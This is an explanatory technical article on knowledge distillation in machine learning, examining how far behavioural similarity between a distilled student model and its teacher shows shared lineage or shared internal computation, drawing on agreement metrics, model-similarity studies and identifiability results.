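# Does a distilled model that behaves like its teacher share the teacher's origin or its internal process?

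## Distillation, and what is meant by behaviour, process and lineage

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Developers use distillation to transfer the abilities of a large language model to a small one, or to merge several specialised models. Some AI companies accuse competitors of using it to copy their products.

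When a small model answers several thousand questions almost exactly as a large one does, the match is weaker evidence than it seems that the small model came from the large one, or that it arrives at its answers in the same way. These are separate conclusions, one about the model's history and the other about how it works now. Explaining why the evidence is weaker requires a few definitions and some detail about what passes from teacher to student.

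### From logits to a loss

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so that unlikely tokens get a larger share.

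*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and a reason for raising T. A well-trained classifier puts nearly all its probability on the right answer, so much of what it has learned shows only in the ratios among the tiny probabilities it gives the wrong answers. It may give one handwritten 2 a one in a million chance of being a 3 and a one in a billion chance of being a 7, and reverse those figures for another 2, which reflects differences in the digits' shapes. Probabilities this small have almost no effect on training at a temperature of 1, but a high temperature increases them enough to affect what the student learns.

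Training then reduces the distance between the student's probabilities q and the teacher's probabilities p. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the student gives little probability to tokens that the teacher favours. Many implementations instead minimise the cross-entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that the cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the teacher's entropy, which the student's training cannot change, so the two objectives are equivalent.

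An example with invented numbers may help. The prompt is "The capital of Australia is", and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 2 | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 |
| Student's logits | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Student's probabilities, T = 1 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |

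At T = 1, with natural logarithms, the three terms of the KL divergence are 0.201, 0.027 and −0.074, which add up to 0.154. Both models rank Canberra first, so they agree perfectly if only the top answer is compared. The loss also reflects the probabilities of Sydney and Melbourne, which the student ranks in the wrong order.

Hinton and colleagues also derive how the loss changes with each of the student's logits: the slope is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. Training moves the logits against the slope. Here it pushes Canberra up in proportion to 0.179, Sydney up by 0.024 and Melbourne down by 0.203. (At higher temperatures these slopes shrink roughly as 1/T², so developers who mix in a second loss on the known correct answers multiply the distillation part by T² to keep the balance.)

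### Soft labels, hard labels and on-policy training

The calculation above uses the teacher's full probabilities, or soft labels. Hinton and colleagues tested how much information these carry on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network, the student, was also trained to match the large one's soft labels, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images, but the student still had the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. After they increased the student's overall tendency to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set.

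Training on soft labels requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which an outsider often lacks, while training on hard labels requires only the teacher's answers or text. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced the hard-label form for machine translation. They took the teacher's highest-scoring translation of each training sentence and trained the student on those translations as if a human had written them. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality.

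A single hard label is a cruder signal. If the teacher's text contains "Canberra", the update in the example pushes Canberra up by 0.335 and both other cities down, even though the student already gives Sydney too little probability. Over many randomly sampled texts, the errors average out because Sydney appears in about 11% of them. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from an AI company, describes sampled text as an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. However, the top-scoring translations used by Kim and Rush are not a random sample. For the German–English pair, each carried on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability, and the student learned nothing directly from the other 98.7%.

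Both forms have a weakness when the training text comes from the teacher or from a fixed collection. The student learns to continue good text, but in use it has to continue its own, which may contain mistakes the teacher would never have made. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text and the teacher score each token. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) puts all these methods into one formula, with one setting for the share of training text that the student writes and another for the measure of distance. Thinking Machines compare ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play in positions a novice will seldom reach, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade the novice's own moves.

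In the example, the student writes "Melbourne" about a quarter of the time. The score for that token, which is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's, is −1.76, so the update makes "Melbourne" less likely. The score for "Canberra" is +0.24. Averaging these scores over what the student writes and reversing the sign gives the reverse KL divergence, 0.252. It uses the same formula with the two models swapped, and it penalises the student above all for writing tokens to which the teacher gives low probability.

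Each token's score depends on the text before it. Thinking Machines give an example of a student that treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and gets it wrong. The tokens that begin the misguided phrases get heavy penalties, but the final wrong answer gets none, because the teacher would also be likely to give that answer after such reasoning.

Developers now use on-policy distillation in building large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on one family of these models, describes training separate experts from the base model for mathematics, coding and other fields. A single student then learns from all the experts by minimising the reverse KL divergence on text it generates itself.

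In all three forms, the loss contains only output probabilities or output text. No term in it refers to the teacher's weights, the learned numbers that make up a network, or to the activity inside the network as it works. Hinton and colleagues saw this as a merit. They wrote that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its weights, but that it is better to think of that knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a network of another shape can also learn. In their speech-recognition experiment, the teacher was the averaged output of ten networks, each from a different random start. It classified 61.1% of the sound frames correctly, against 58.9% for one ordinary network. A single student network trained on that average reached 60.8% without running ten networks and averaging their outputs.

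### Three relations between two models

Behavioural closeness is the similarity of two models' outputs on a stated set of inputs under a stated measure. Both the inputs and the measure matter. In the three-cities example, the same two models agree completely when compared by top answer but not when compared by KL divergence.

The internal process is the computation that leads from a model's input to its output, meaning which parts of the network pick up which information and what later parts do with it. Two computer programs can sort any list into the same order, one by inserting items one at a time and the other by merging sorted halves, and the sorted lists won't show which program used which method. Similarly, Haskins and Adams (2025) found in *Distilled Circuits* that student models, including DistilGPT-2, can reorganise, compress or drop some of the teacher's internal components while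 keeping the teacher's broad behaviour.

Lineage concerns a model's history and covers two different links. One is weight ancestry, which two models share when the weights of one derive from the other's, or when both derive from an earlier model. A fine-tuned copy, made by training a finished model further on new data, has this link to its original, as does a pruned copy, made by removing some of the model's parts. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, do not count a student that starts from fresh random weights as a weight descendant of its teacher, however perfectly it imitates the teacher's outputs.

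Such a student has the other link, training on outputs. It learned from text or probabilities that the teacher produced and received none of the teacher's weights. The two links can trace back to different models, even from different developers. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on answers from larger models, several of them from other developers. A Gemma model trained on the answers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B still has its weight ancestry at Google.

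A student can also get its starting weights from the same model that teaches it. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes models made by pruning a larger model, Mistral Small 3.1, in stages, with that same larger model as the teacher throughout. On-policy training makes such combinations likely because it needs a student that can already write passably. Agarwal and colleagues state this requirement and begin with fine-tuned models, not random weights. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with Qwen3-8B, the finished model of the same size and family, as its teacher. A model labelled "distilled" may therefore not fit the clean case in the definitions, in which the student starts from fresh weights.

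A model with neither link to the teacher is an independent model. It is needed as a control to measure how much agreement arises without either link. Independent language models are hard to find, and Rawat and colleagues describe the lineages of current models as deeply entangled. For their controlled tests they chose pairs mainly from different American companies, reasoning that legal constraints limit distillation between them. They concede that earlier distillation is harder to rule out for the Qwen models they added.

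Four cases show that the links and the behaviour vary separately. In three of them, the figures for weight ancestry are lineage scores that Thakur and Khoury compute from the weights alone. Related models score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0.

| Case | Example | Weight ancestry | Training on outputs | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights, changed behaviour | Small networks fine-tuned to compute a different function (Thakur and Khoury) | Yes, score 0.94 | No | Follows the new function |
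| Fresh weights, matched behaviour | Small language models distilled from a teacher of the same design (Thakur and Khoury) | No, score 0.002 | Yes | Same top token as the teacher 79% of the time |
| No link, similar behaviour | Models of that design trained separately on the same stories (Thakur and Khoury) | No, score 0.003 | No | Same top token about 78% of the time |
| Copied weights plus distillation | Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, a pruned copy with its original as teacher | Yes | Yes | Keeps 49.2% of the original's score on school mathematics |

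The second and third rows come from one experiment and differ by 1.4 percentage points. Models with no link at all came that close to the 79%, so a reader who saw only that figure could mistake it for a sign of descent. A raw percentage of agreement therefore means little without the control beside it. These models were tiny, with about 30 million weights, and were trained on simple stories in which the next word is often easy to guess, so the figures are no guide to how large models compare.

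CodeLlama-7B, a programming model, is a public counterpart to the first row. Its developers started from Llama 2 and trained it extensively. Its lineage score against Llama 2 has fallen to 0.336, but seven separately trained models of the same design scored no higher than 0.0004.

The last row is the most surprising, because it shows that a student may fail to behave like its teacher even when every link is present, including the teacher's weights and outputs. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that this student was made by removing half of its parent's prunable structure and then training on about 94 billion tokens with the parent as teacher. The student solves 23.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The retention figure implies that the parent solves about 48.6%, so one must succeed where the other fails on at least 24%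 of the problems. This is only one model, and a different pruning recipe might have done better.

Two inferences from similar behaviour are therefore open to question. The first is that one model descends from the other, through its weights or through training on its outputs. The models may instead have learned similar things from similar data. The second is that the models compute their answers in similar ways. Different computations can produce the same answers, as with the two sorting programs.

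Showing that two models share a lineage would not show that they share a process, or the reverse. A proven copy may have had so much further training that it now works differently from the original, and two models with no common history may have learned the same method because the task rewards it. Establishing lineage requires evidence about the past, such as traces in the weights or a preference for one teacher's phrasing that an independent model lacks. To show that two models share a process, someone has to intervene in the internal workings of both.

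## How closely students match their teachers, and how closely unrelated models match each other

Each of the usual measures of behavioural closeness leaves out some information. The crudest is the accuracy gap, the difference between two models' test scores, which doesn't show which questions each model gets right. Two models that both score 50% have a gap of zero, even if one is right on exactly the questions the other gets wrong.

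Top-1 agreement, the share of inputs on which both models rank the same answer first, would expose that case, but it ignores confidence, as with the three cities. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with questions that have two possible answers. If one model gives the answers 49% and 51% and the other gives them 51% and 49%, their top answers differ although their probabilities are nearly the same. If one model gives 99% and 1% and the other 51% and 49%, their top answers match, although the first model is nearly certain and the second is close to guessing. The KL divergence is about 0.0008 in the first case and 0.62 in the second, so it rates the first pair as more similar, the reverse of top-1 agreement.

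The KL divergence also has drawbacks. It requires the models' probabilities, and it weights each output by the teacher's probability, so errors on outputs the teacher rarely produces barely affect it.

To compare free text, researchers often use BLEU, a score based on the word sequences two texts share, or embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors is close to 1 for similar texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Both methods give higher scores to texts with the same topic and phrasing, whether or not their claims are true.

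### Agreement that accuracy alone produces

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. If each is 90% accurate and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions. Both are wrong on another 1%, where they may choose the same wrong answer. Two models that are 50% accurate are both right on only 25%.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, show how agreement between models can mislead. They imagine three separately trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of the items, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. The middle model would therefore look like the better copy of the strongest, even though neither was copied from it.

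The usual correction subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that could remain:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a negative score means that they agree less often. An older version of this measure, error consistency, asks only whether both models are right or both wrong, so it counts two different wrong answers as a match. Goel and colleagues' measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), distinguishes between wrong answers and uses the models' probabilities. For a set of N multiple-choice questions, its two ingredients are

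observed agreement = (1/N) Σₓ Σᵢ p₁(oᵢ) p₂(oᵢ)

chance agreement = p̄₁ p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · (1/N) Σₓ 1/(nₓ − 1)

Here p₁(oᵢ) and p₂(oᵢ) are the probabilities that the two models give to option i of question x, and nₓ is the number of options. The models' average probabilities for the correct option are p̄₁ and p̄₂. The observed part is the probability that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, so two identical copies score below 1 unless they give one option a probability of 1 on every question. If the probabilities are unavailable, the chosen option gets a probability of 1 and the others 0.

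Suppose each question has four options and both models are 90% accurate. Chance agreement is then 0.81 + 0.01/3, or 0.813. If the models agree on 90% of questions, κ is 0.46. For two models that are 50% accurate, chance agreement is 0.333, so the same 90% agreement gives a κ of 0.85 and is much stronger evidence of similarity than it is for the more accurate pair.

The correction accounts for the models' accuracy but not for the difficulty of the questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions, 80 of which are so easy that every competent model answers them correctly. Each of the other 20 has one tempting wrong answer, which each model has an even chance of choosing. Two unrelated models will both be right on about 5 of these 20 questions and give the same wrong answer on about 5 more. Each is 90% accurate, they agree on 90 questions, and κ is again 0.46. A positive score therefore shows that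 two models share more errors than their accuracy predicts, but the difficulty of the questions may be the only reason.

Stanton and colleagues use a control that also deals with this problem. They train a second student by the same procedure from a different, independently trained teacher, and measure how often it agrees with the first teacher. Only the real student's agreement above that rate can count as imitation of the first teacher in particular.

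### Students that could have matched their teachers

Their 2021 experiments were mainly on image classifiers. For an easy task, the teacher was a small network trained on 200 handwritten digits. A student of the same design, trained on enough images labelled by the teacher, agreed with it on over 99% of the test images.

The researchers then tested ResNet-56, a much deeper network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Teacher and student again had the same design, so the student had the capacity to match the teacher perfectly. But they agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the training set. With few added images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it cannot have copied the teacher exactly.

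More varied training images helped only a little. When the teacher averaged five networks, the best recipe produced a student that agreed with it on 86% of the test images. The control students often came close to the real students, even though they had learned to imitate a different teacher.

The main obstacle was the training itself. Students often disagreed with their teachers even on the images used for distillation, so the problem couldn't be only a failure to generalise to new images. A smaller network, ResNet-20, matched a teacher with the same architecture on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000.

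Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a blend of the teacher's finished weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the blend, the trained student still imitated the teacher poorly. At 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Since a near-perfect match appeared in this setting only when the student had inherited some of the teacher's finished weights, very close agreement on a hard task suggests that a student's weights came partly from the teacher's. Close agreement is much weaker evidence of this on an easy task, as the handwritten digit results show.

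Sharing a starting point had no such effect. Students that started from the teacher's initial random weights had a test agreement of 77.1% and a KL divergence of 0.838, compared with 77.2% and 0.836 for students with a fresh start. The internal activations of teacher and student were slightly more alike with the shared start, but neither measure of behaviour reflected this difference.

Language models differ from these classifiers because a student usually starts distillation with a good command of language. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models from the Qwen and Llama families into smaller members of the same families. Small Qwen students agreed with a teacher of 14 billion parameters (weights) on 89.1% of one set of simple arithmetic problems and 94.5% of another. These figures are not corrected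 for accuracy, and models that solve nearly all of an easy set will agree on nearly all of it. The students also share a developer with their teacher, which probably raises baseline agreement further.

Across the students, agreement with the teacher had no significant relation to accuracy on four of the six sets of mathematics problems and a negative relation on the other two. Ramesh and colleagues also used BLEU to compare the students' written reasoning with the teacher's. Distillation made the two more similar than ordinary fine-tuning did, but on these problems the students whose reasoning was most similar to the teacher's were no more accurate than the others.

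### Imitating a style without the ability

A student can resemble its teacher closely in manner while lacking much of its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the imitation's answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's own, and judged about 70% of them to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

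Training on the broad collection of conversations, however, did not improve the original models' scores on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, and sometimes lowered them. In one example, a user asks how one machine-learning method improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitation both respond with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the imitation's is entirely wrong, but a rater without expertise could easily miss this.

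Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate about 6,000 questions and answers like those in one test of factual knowledge. A model trained on them quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. The training data therefore determined which abilities improved, while ChatGPT's style carried over to almost all of the imitation models' output.

The models in that study were weak by today's standards, and newer students have acquired more of their teachers' abilities. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six students that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its R1 model. The students averaged 90.0% on a set of reasoning tasks, and the best reached 96.4%, compared with 97.2% for R1.

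Hu and colleagues also counted the tokens each model used to reason about each question, as a rough measure of effort. The students' overall spread of effort resembled R1's, but they often used many tokens on different questions than R1 did. Across questions, their effort had an average correlation of only 0.32 with R1's, compared with 0.39 for similar models without this distillation. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but there is no sign that distillation brought the students' effort closer to R1's. The comparison models were instruction-tuned versions from the same families, not the students' raw base models, so they don't show exactly what the students were like before distillation. The length of a text is also only weak evidence about the process that produced it.

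*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) gives some evidence in the other direction. In one test, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the reasoning of a Qwen model that had itself been distilled from R1. The test scored the sentences in 128 reasoning texts by their importance to each model. After training, the sentences most important to the student matched those most important to its teacher more closely than before. The test compared the student with itself before training, so it cannot show whether another teacher's reasoning would have had the same effect.

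Some stylistic habits transfer almost completely. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on 40,000 chemistry solutions by Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The original Qwen model backtracked in its reasoning 11.9 times per thousand tokens, compared with 0.23 times in Kimi K3's solutions and 0.27 times in the trained student's. This match doesn't establish that rare backtracking is characteristic of Kimi K3, because the prompt asked for a concise, structured solution and the model had access to the recorded product of each reaction while it wrote. Either could explain why it backtracked so little, so the student may have picked up a style that Kimi K3 doesn't use elsewhere.

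### How alike unrelated models sound

Similar style is evidence that one model descends from another only if unrelated models are less similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar different models' answers are when a question has no single right answer. They gave 100 such prompts to more than 70 models, sampled 50 answers per prompt from each, and compared the answers' embeddings. For the 25 models they describe in most detail, the average cosine similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

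Some of the closest pairs were models from rival companies. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a short description of some iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and shared several other phrases.

The only reference point for these figures was the similarity of answers to different prompts, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is too low, because any two sensible answers to the same prompt will be more alike than an answer about a religious society and one about oxygen in the air. They argue that a fairer baseline is the similarity of answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as one comparing time to a river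 and another comparing it to a thief. Using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 for such pairs.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) added a comparison with people in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages, each with about three human answers, from a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and gave the same prompts to 23 openly available models. All three groups used the same embedding model, so the table shows their results together, although the prompts and the sets of models differ.

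| Pair of answers | Cosine similarity | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, two people | 0.657 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, two different models | 0.71 to 0.82 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Same prompt, two different models, 13 languages | 0.750 | Davey and colleagues |
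| Same prompt, one model answering repeatedly | 0.857 | Davey and colleagues |

The range for different models starts almost exactly where the range for different ideas ends. Some of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues report between models may therefore arise simply because the models answered the same prompt in a similar format. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that an effect remains after their correction, since the original pairs exceed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as their different-idea pairs. But that comparison uses pairs of answers from a single model, so it provides little evidence about two models from different companies.

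The human answers are stronger evidence that different models are unusually alike. Models resembled each other more than people did in 12 of the 13 languages, while in Basque people were more alike. Davey and colleagues' models came from five families, and every pair of families scored at least 0.717, well above the human score of 0.657.

Length may account for part of that gap, because the models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human answers 585. Davey and colleagues checked this for repeated answers from the same model by cutting every answer to 500 characters and counting shared sequences of letters. The gap between models and people hardly changed. They did not repeat the check for pairs of different models, where the result depends on a single embedding model.

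Much of this work was motivated by worries about creativity, so it asks whether models are less varied than people. For questions of descent, it matters more that models with no known link already have high similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Two models may both give this answer because each separately learned it from the many people who have used it since antiquity.

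### Shared mistakes

Shared mistakes look like better evidence than shared correct answers, because good models tend to agree on correct answers whether or not they have anything else in common. Goel and colleagues cite an argument that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, so mistakes can serve as a proxy for mechanisms that nobody can inspect. Even if that is so, similar mistakes don't prove similar mechanisms, since two models, like the two sorting programs, can produce the same output in different ways.

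Unrelated models share many mistakes, and more capable models share more. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and computed CAPA within each group, on two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped beyond what accuracy predicts. The researchers compared only models from different developers, so that distillation or further training of the same model would not distort the result. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so the researchers do not consider difficulty an important explanation of the trend.

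Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and corrected for chance agreement, accounting for how strongly the other 36 models converged on the same wrong answer to each question. They found no link between similar writing and shared mistakes when they measured similarity with embeddings. The pairs with the most similar open-ended answers had an average corrected score of 0.141 for shared mistakes, and the pairs with the least similar answers had 0.139.

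A different comparison of the same texts predicted shared mistakes better. Tieman and Markou compressed pairs of answers with a standard algorithm, which saves more space when the second text repeats patterns from the first. They then removed the part of the result that depends only on how often each character occurs. Shared mistakes fell from 0.167 in the closest pairs to 0.086 in the most distant ones. The order of characters in a text carries some information about shared failures that its general meaning doesn't. Tieman and Markou describe their measure as a relation between outputs and do not claim to have recovered the computation inside the models.

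### Why a clean control is hard to find

These resemblances have several plausible causes, but researchers have not established how much each contributes. The simplest is that the task limits the answers. Models that answer a question correctly give the same answer, and a prompt for a company motto or a metaphor has a few obvious responses. Developers also train on overlapping collections of web text, so their models encounter the same facts, errors and clichés. Goel and colleagues looked at models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual architecture, and suggest that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models' errors more diverse.

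Another likely cause is post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and shared errors was stronger in post-trained models. Davey and colleagues speculate that the two most varied families in their study had less post-training, but they did not test this.

The remaining cause is that some supposedly unrelated models have learned from each other's outputs. Jiang and colleagues mention contamination with synthetic data as one possible explanation for their results, but they can't confirm it because developers keep training details private. Any developer who gathers web text may pick up another model's outputs by accident. For their imitation experiments, Gudibande and colleagues collected about 50,000 usable ChatGPT conversations from a website where users had posted them, without querying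 ChatGPT.

This is a problem for every comparison that needs an independent model. Suppose a suspected student agrees with a teacher on 85% of the items and an unrelated model would agree on 78%, an excess of 7 percentage points. If the control model also learned from the teacher's text and agrees on 83%, the excess falls to 2 points, and an analyst may wrongly clear the suspect. The opposite mistake is also possible, because two models that both learned from a third will resemble each other more than independent models do, and one may look like the other's student. Leaving out pairs from the same developer, as Goel and colleagues did, prevents neither mistake when models learn from text produced by another company's model.

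Researchers can avoid the problem by training the controls themselves, from random weights and on data they know, as Thakur and Khoury did with their small story-writing models. Training such a control at the scale of a leading commercial model would be extremely expensive. A cheaper choice is a model finished before the teacher existed, which cannot have learned from it. Such a model will usually be weaker and trained on older data, which lowers its agreement with the teacher for reasons unrelated to descent.

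## When matching outputs force matching representations

Real students disagree with their teachers on at least some inputs, but it is easier to reason about an ideal case in which two models give identical output probabilities on every possible input. If both models end the way language models do, this match also fixes the vector in the last layer. That vector is only a small part of the network, however, and the guarantee nearly disappears when the match is close but inexact.

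### What exact equality fixes

A language model's last step is simple. The earlier layers turn the text so far, x, into a single vector f(x), the embedding. Each token y in the vocabulary has its own vector g(y), the unembedding. The token's logit is the dot product of the two (multiply the matching entries and add the results), and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

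Many image classifiers have the same form, with labels in place of tokens. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that the outputs of such models determine their representations up to a linear transformation. Suppose two models have the same vocabulary, use vectors of the same length m, and give identical probabilities for every x and y. If the first model also satisfies a condition called diversity, there is an invertible m × m matrix A such that, for every x and y,

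f(x) = A f′(x) and g̃(y) = A⁻ᵀ g̃′(y)

The primes mark the second model, and A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. The vector g̃(y) = g(y) − g(y₀) is the unembedding of y minus that of a fixed token y₀.

Diversity means that the model's embeddings span all m dimensions, and so do its shifted unembeddings. This requires more tokens than dimensions, which is normal for language models. GPT-2, for instance, has about 50,000 tokens and only about a thousand dimensions.

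The proof starts from the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of y and y₀, which equals f(x)·g̃(y) because the sum in the softmax cancels. If the two models' probabilities are equal, these log-ratios are equal too. Diversity guarantees m tokens whose shifted unembeddings are linearly independent, which gives m equations for the m entries of f(x). Solving them gives f(x) as a matrix multiplied by f′(x), and the matrix is the same for every x.

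In the earlier example of three cities, with Melbourne as y₀, one model might represent the prompt as (3, 1), Canberra as (1, 0), Sydney as (0, 1) and Melbourne as (0, 0). Another might represent the prompt as (4, 2), Canberra as (0.5, 0.5), Sydney as (0.5, −0.5) and Melbourne as (0, 0). Both produce the logits 3 for Canberra, 1 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne. The first model's prompt vector consists of half the sum and half the difference of the entries in the second model's prompt vector. If the models agree on every prompt, the same rule converts all their other prompt vectors.

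Two models related in this way share everything that a linear formula can extract from their final vectors. Researchers often fit such formulas, called linear probes, to test whether a model's vectors encode a property such as the truth of a statement. The vectors' individual entries, their lengths and the angles between them may differ from one model to the other.

The result reveals little about the internal process because its proof recovers f(x) from m log-ratios of output probabilities, so the final vector is essentially the model's output in another form. If two models have equal outputs, the result forces their final vectors to match even if the models are independent. The match therefore adds no evidence that they compute alike or that one descends from the other.

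The result does not constrain anything before the final vector. The two networks can have different architectures and different numbers of layers, and they can compute f(x) differently, like the two sorting programs. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) describe extending such results to earlier layers as an open problem. The result also does not apply to many students, because it requires both vectors to have length m and developers often make a student narrower than its teacher.

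### Why a small difference matters

Two models' outputs are never exactly equal in practice, so the theorem is useful only if nearly equal outputs imply nearly equivalent representations. Nielsen and colleagues proved that this doesn't always hold. For any KL divergence above zero, two models' outputs can be at least that close while their embeddings are far from linearly related.

A simplified version of their construction has an image classifier with four labels and two-dimensional vectors. In the teacher, the unembedding for "truck" points north, "automobile" east, "ship" south and "horse" west, and all four have length ρ. Each image's embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as the unembedding of its correct label. The logits for a photograph of a truck are therefore ρ for "truck", 0 for "automobile" and "horse", and −ρ for "ship".

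The student has the same arrangement, except that "automobile" and "ship" are swapped, along with the embeddings of their images. It gives the truck photograph ρ for "truck", 0 for "ship" and "horse", and −ρ for "automobile". The two models always choose the same label with the same confidence and differ only in how they rank the wrong labels.

No linear transformation turns one model's embeddings into the other's. Truck and ship images have opposite arrows in the teacher but perpendicular arrows in the student, and a linear transformation always keeps opposite arrows opposite. The KL divergence is still small when the arrows are long. For every image it is ρ(1 − e^−ρ) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^−ρ), which is 0.13 when ρ is 3 and about 0.0000003 when ρ is 18. When ρ is 18, the teacher gives "automobile" a probability of about 15 in a billion for the truck photograph, so the student's error in that probability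 adds almost nothing to the divergence.

Nielsen and colleagues ran a numerical version and compared the embeddings by their mean canonical correlation. This measure finds the direction in each model's embedding space along which the two sets of embeddings correlate best, repeats the search for the remaining directions, and averages the correlations. It is 1 if the embeddings are linear transformations of each other and close to 0 if they have no linear relation. As the researchers increased the length of the unembeddings from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

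A high temperature would reveal some of what the KL divergence misses. A temperature of 6 divides all the logits by 6, which turns the compass models with ρ = 18 into those with ρ = 3 and raises their KL divergence from 0.0000003 to 0.13. Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature for the same reason.

The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but ordinary training may rarely produce them. Nielsen and colleagues looked for them by repeatedly training a classifier with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. Truck images clustered between automobiles and ships in one run and between automobiles and horses in another. The two models performed almost equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their embeddings had a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55.

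That pair supports the theorem less than it first appears to, because the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so their outputs were not close. The result shows only that similar performance can go with different representations. The networks also had to fit ten categories into two dimensions, so which categories ended up side by side could differ between them. A wider embedding would leave more room for the representations to agree.

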